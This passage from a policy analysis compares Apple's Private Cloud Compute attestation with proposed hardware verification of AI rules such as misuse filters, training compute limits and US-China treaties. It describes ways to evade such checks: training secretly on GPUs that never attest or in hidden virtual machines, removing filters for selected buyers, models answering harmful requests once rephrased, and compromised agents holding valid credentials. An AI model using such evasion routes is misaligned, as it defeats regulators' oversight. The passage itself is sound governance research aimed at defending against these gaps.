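| The chip | The computation itself | No such chip is ready |

**Customers' software** is the closest match to an iPhone. It could soon be practical at a large AI company, because a small group of OpenAI's business customers began trying attested servers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

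An iPhone user wants the check to succeed because it protects her own email, but a filter against dangerous requests protects other people, so a customer who wants help with a cyberattack would willingly use a server that fails the check. Customers' software is therefore better suited to checking rules that protect the customers themselves, such as privacy rules or a promise that they are getting the model they paid for. Honest customers could still detect a developer that had removed the misuse filter for everyone, but not one that had removed it only for certain buyers.

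**A key-release service** can refuse the key to the encrypted weights to any server without the approved image, filter and settings. That server then can't run the model, whether or not the customer cares. In commercial systems, the model's owner usually decides when to release the key, to protect the weights from the data centre. Splitting the key would suit a regulator better, because a server would then need one part from the developer and another from the regulator. CORDE already does something similar for saved conversations. Its log releases the decryption key only to a server that runs the expected software and writes to the same log.

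A key service would be weak against the developer, which trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy. It would be much more effective against a company that only receives the encrypted weights, such as a foreign data centre or a business that licenses the model. Binding the developer as well would require training on attested servers that never release the weights unencrypted. A server that has already received the key could also keep running after the regulator withdrew approval. To limit how long, the approved software could delete the key every 24 hours unless the service renews it.

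**A cloud provider** can cut off a developer quickly, and it could require a valid attestation and log entry to rent GPUs. But it can't see inside a confidential virtual machine, so it would depend on the attestation like everyone else, and it would lose a large customer by cutting off the developer.

An intermediary that sells access to models may have similar power. After a security researcher found signs that some AI providers were leaking prompts, the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and Miller reports that this fell to zero after 11 November. OpenRouter acted on evidence of a leak, not a failed attestation, but a marketplace could check attestations automatically.

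**The chip** could block a model from running even when the developer owns the data centre and has its own copy of the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explores this idea, known as flexHEG, for the British research agency ARIA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small processor that would monitor every instruction and data transfer and enforce agreed limits. For the filter rule, the processor might block weights c41b from running unless the approved filter was also present.

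*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips and devices added to existing ones. One option is to repurpose the network controller, which connects a chip to others. This might be easier to add, but a controller can only block communication, so it would suit rules about large clusters better than a rule about one server.

These designs are still at the research stage, and a faulty update to the supervising processors could stop every chip in a data centre. An agreement would have to specify who can change the chips' rules and how the owner can restart stopped chips.

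## Where the comparison with Apple fails

A secret PCC server would be of little use to Apple, because phones would not send it any data to process. But a developer that wants to train a model in secret already has the chips and the training data, and doesn't need anything from anyone who might ask for an attestation first.

### GPUs that never attest

Imagine a developer with 100,000 GPUs. It logs the software on 95% of them, and those GPUs attest whenever a regulator asks. The other 5,000 spend 90 days training a model in secret. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but GPUs in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that. The total is:

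5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The secret run would pass that figure after 58 days. The Act allows such models but requires their developers to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents. It also relies on developers to report how much computing they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. The developer could leave the run out of its report and still say truthfully that 95% of its GPUs attest.

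How much the gap matters depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposed international agreements, whose limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Training operations | Where the figure comes from | Time for 5,000 GPUs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A draft treaty from MIRI | 6 days |
| 10²⁵ | The EU AI Act and one proposed agreement | 58 days |
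| 10²⁶ | Researchers who want to raise the EU's threshold | 19 months |
| 10²⁷ | Two other proposed agreements | 16 years |

A regulator would need attestations from about 96.8% of the 100,000 GPUs to keep any secret run below 10²⁵ operations over 90 days. Over a year, it would need 99.2%, because fewer than 800 GPUs could reach the limit in that time.

An operator could also hide work on GPUs that do attest, because their host could be running a second virtual machine that doesn't attest. In the MIRI fellowship post, Gloria Z estimates that secret work using 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That rough estimate assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the work would take about 290 days.

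Apple's version of PCC on Google Cloud suggests a partial answer, because Apple applies its transparency rules to the host as well. A regulator could require host software that starts only approved virtual machines. Gloria Z also suggests surprise tests. An auditor could demand a quick calculation on the weights that are supposed to be in a GPU's memory, and a GPU that had loaded a different model couldn't return the correct result in time.

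### What registries, power monitoring and inspections add

Attestation can't reveal undeclared GPUs, though other tools could cover some of what it misses. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A chip registry would show how many GPUs should be attesting. Without one, a regulator that receives attestations from 95,000 GPUs can't tell whether the developer owns 100,000 GPUs or 200,000. An inspector could also use the registry to pick 100 GPUs at random and ask for their attestations from the past 90 days. If 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 GPUs had none, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

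Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, and the secret run in the example needs half of 1% of that million.

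Power monitoring could find a data centre that isn't in the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 Nvidia H100s use about 130 MW, so 5,000 would use about 6.5 MW. Satellite images may miss a data centre of that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, which need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one.

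Electricity records help only a little in finding a secret run of this size. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Scher and Thiergart add that a state might generate the electricity covertly, since some warships carry large enough reactors. They also estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same run would need only about 1.6 MW in three years.

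Power monitoring works better at a site the developer has declared. If the developer claimed that 5,000 working GPUs were idle, it would have to explain the extra 6.5 MW of power use. But if it said they were answering customers' requests, the regulator would need to know what kind of work they were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator that was disguising its work.

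Inspectors can enter a building and check its design, a practice that Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This could reveal a hidden room full of GPUs. Cameras could show whether anyone moves chips out of a declared site. Whistleblowers or records from companies that sell data-centre equipment could point inspectors to an undeclared site.

None of this guarantees complete coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also note that the 10 MW figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If attestation provided reliable evidence about declared GPUs, though, inspectors could spend less time on those and more on looking for undeclared ones.

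### A log entry imposes no penalty

Apple built PCC to attract customers who care about privacy, and it can withdraw the feature if the scheme doesn't work. It has little to gain from secretly reading customers' emails and a lot to lose if someone finds out. But an AI developer might gain a year's lead over its competitors by breaking a rule, and a state might gain a military advantage.

A log makes it more likely that someone will catch the offender, which isn't enough by itself. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G* if it goes unnoticed, and that there is a probability *p* of detection. A developer that gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pP*, so the penalty has to exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a gain of $1 billion:

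| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $9 billion |
| 50% | More than $1 billion |
| 90% | More than $111 million |

If there is no penalty, cheating pays on average at any chance of detection below 100%.

Certificate Transparency works well partly because browser makers can severely penalize a certificate authority without a court or a treaty. If they stop accepting its certificates, websites have no reason to buy them, and the authority may lose its whole business.

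Nobody has comparable power over every AI developer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the parties should respond once they detect a violation. Their system could penalise a violator by cutting off its data centre's power or by refusing to transfer chips outside the agreement. Refusing chips looks more like what browser makers do, since a developer that can't buy the next generation will fall behind. But it would take effect slowly, and the developer would keep its existing chips and the model it had trained in secret.

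States may also have less reason to cheat than this suggests. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right, neither government is likely to hold back without evidence that the other is doing the same. Logs and attestations could supply some of that evidence.

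Companies also have a commercial reason to build these tools, because customers want private AI services. Gloria Z argues that regulators should use this demand, but warns that a company gains little by making its product secure against a hostile state. Customers will probably pay for protection against hackers and careless staff, but governments would have to pay for protection against hostile states.

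### Chips and keys that mostly come from American companies

Most iPhone owners never think about having to trust a few American companies, but a Chinese official who had to rely on the same companies to verify an AI agreement would think about it a great deal. The chip and cloud companies in RAND's guide to confidential computing are AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All of them are based in the United States except Arm, which is British. Nvidia is also based in the United States.

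An American chip maker, perhaps under pressure from its government, could sign a false report that a Chinese data centre had run a forbidden program, and China would struggle to disprove it. The chip maker could also sign a report clearing an American developer that was breaking the rules. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relied entirely on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

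The United States may soon face the same problem in reverse. If China builds its own chips, American inspectors would have to decide whether to believe attestations from them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

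Rival states could adapt Apple's rule of using two roots of trust from independent vendors. Each server could have one security chip from each side, and a relying party could require both to sign the same measurement, so that neither side could forge a report alone. Apple's own suppliers on Google Cloud wouldn't be enough, because Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American. If the chips reported different measurements, or one failed to sign, inspectors would have to examine the server. Each state would also have to accept a rival's chip inside its data centres, and would reasonably worry about spying.

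Open chip designs would help with that worry, because a state's engineers could study a published design for backdoors, although they would still need a way to check that the finished chip matched it. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security chips. Today's products were designed for a less hostile setting. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing in the cloud as essentially a joint product of the chip makers and the cloud companies, which have given up resistance to physical attacks for speed.

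So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that anyone could verify. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

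Bessent made the most specific point, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI. It would be very hard to turn this into a claim that hardware could support. An attestation might show that a targeting program prompts a person for approval, but not that the person considered the decision before approving it. None of these accounts mentions inspections, shared logs or any other means of checking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides were still divided over AI chips and export controls. That division would make it harder to agree on whose hardware to trust.

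### Research code changes every day

Apple logs a PCC release, and its nodes use that release to answer requests until the next one is ready, so a single inspection can cover a very large number of requests. But researchers keep changing their code as they try ideas. Even one long training run may use several versions, because staff fix mistakes and restart from a saved copy of the weights.

A hypothetical company with 500 researchers who each start two runs a day with altered code would add 1,000 entries to its log every day. If each entry took an inspector a day to review, the company would need 1,000 inspectors to keep up. A rule that required approval in advance would nearly halt the research.

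Logging a part of the system that rarely changes would be more practical. A small launcher program could start every job and record its GPU count, its running time, and the hashes of its code and weights. Inspectors would study the launcher carefully and examine the research code only if they had reason to look at a particular run. To check the records, an auditor could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. Gloria Z suggests doing this inside a second protected machine to keep the data and model private.

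This would suit a limit on computing power, because the launcher doesn't need information about the code's purpose or an exact count of operations. A 30-day job on 1,000 GPUs, for example, can't exceed 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations if each GPU performs at most 10¹⁵ a second. A rule against training a model for a particular purpose would be much harder to check, since someone would have to examine the code and data.

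More exact counting would need better hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and related controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

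Large training runs also involve far more machines than a PCC request. A run on 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links inside each server, but the servers would also have to protect the traffic between them and check one another's attestations, much as PCC's proxy nodes do.

If each of the 1,250 servers had a 0.1% chance of failing attestation on a given day, there would be a 71% chance that at least one failed. A phone can use another node if one fails, but all the servers in a training run work on the same model, so one failure may interrupt the rest. A workable rule would let the developer bring in a spare server and explain the failure afterwards.

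### The same weights can behave well or badly

Apple's main promises about PCC concern what the software does with data. An inspector can read a software image and find the code that copies emails, but she can't find dangerous behavior by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

A hash of the weights doesn't show how a model will behave. Any change to the weights gives a new hash, whether the model's behaviour changes greatly or not at all. Even if the hash hasn't changed, a model may refuse a harmful request and then answer it when someone rephrases it. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use.

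*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An agent may present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation can help expose this, but the paper argues that verifying an agent's hardware isn't enough to govern it. Regulators also need evidence of what the agent can do, which the paper calls *capability attestation*.

Attested test scores are one example of this evidence, and Jin and colleagues list similar work on certifying a model's fairness. A regulator can learn much more from these results than from a hash, but only about situations that resemble the tests.

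Identifying a model's weights is still useful once somebody discovers a problem with them. A batch number lets a regulator recall the right boxes of a medicine, even though it doesn't show that the medicine is safe. If the weights c41b turned out to help people carry out cyberattacks, the log would show which services had declared them, and customers' software could refuse them from then on. The log wouldn't help with undeclared copies.

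### Which uses fit best

This ranking runs from the use that can borrow the most from PCC to the one that can borrow the least.

1. Private inference, in which a company answers customers' requests without being able to read them, is what Apple built. The customer wants the check to succeed, the software is fairly stable, and the promise is about handling data. It is still unusual. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four major AI vendors it examined offered attested hardware through their programming interfaces, although OpenAI began testing it with a few customers in November.

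2. Filtered public services do the same kind of work on the same kind of server, so a regulator could reuse most of the design. The fit is worse because some customers would like to avoid the filter, and because nobody can tell from a hash how well the filter works.

3. Third-party testing comes close behind, and someone who cared mainly about ease of construction might put it second. A test is short, can run on a few GPUs and lets both sides keep their secrets. But no customer's device refuses anything while the test runs, and the score matters only if it predicts how the model will behave in use.

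4. Training limits run into the coverage problem directly, since the developer needs nobody's cooperation to use an undeclared GPU. Attestation could confirm how much computing went into a declared run, once it works across thousands of GPUs. A regulator would have to combine it with a chip registry and inspections to learn anything about the others.

5. Treaties between rivals have all the difficulties of training limits, and each side also has reason to doubt the other's chips. Attestation could still confirm narrow claims about declared machines, such as which model a data centre is serving. For the broader claims, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including secure counters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are also the least developed.
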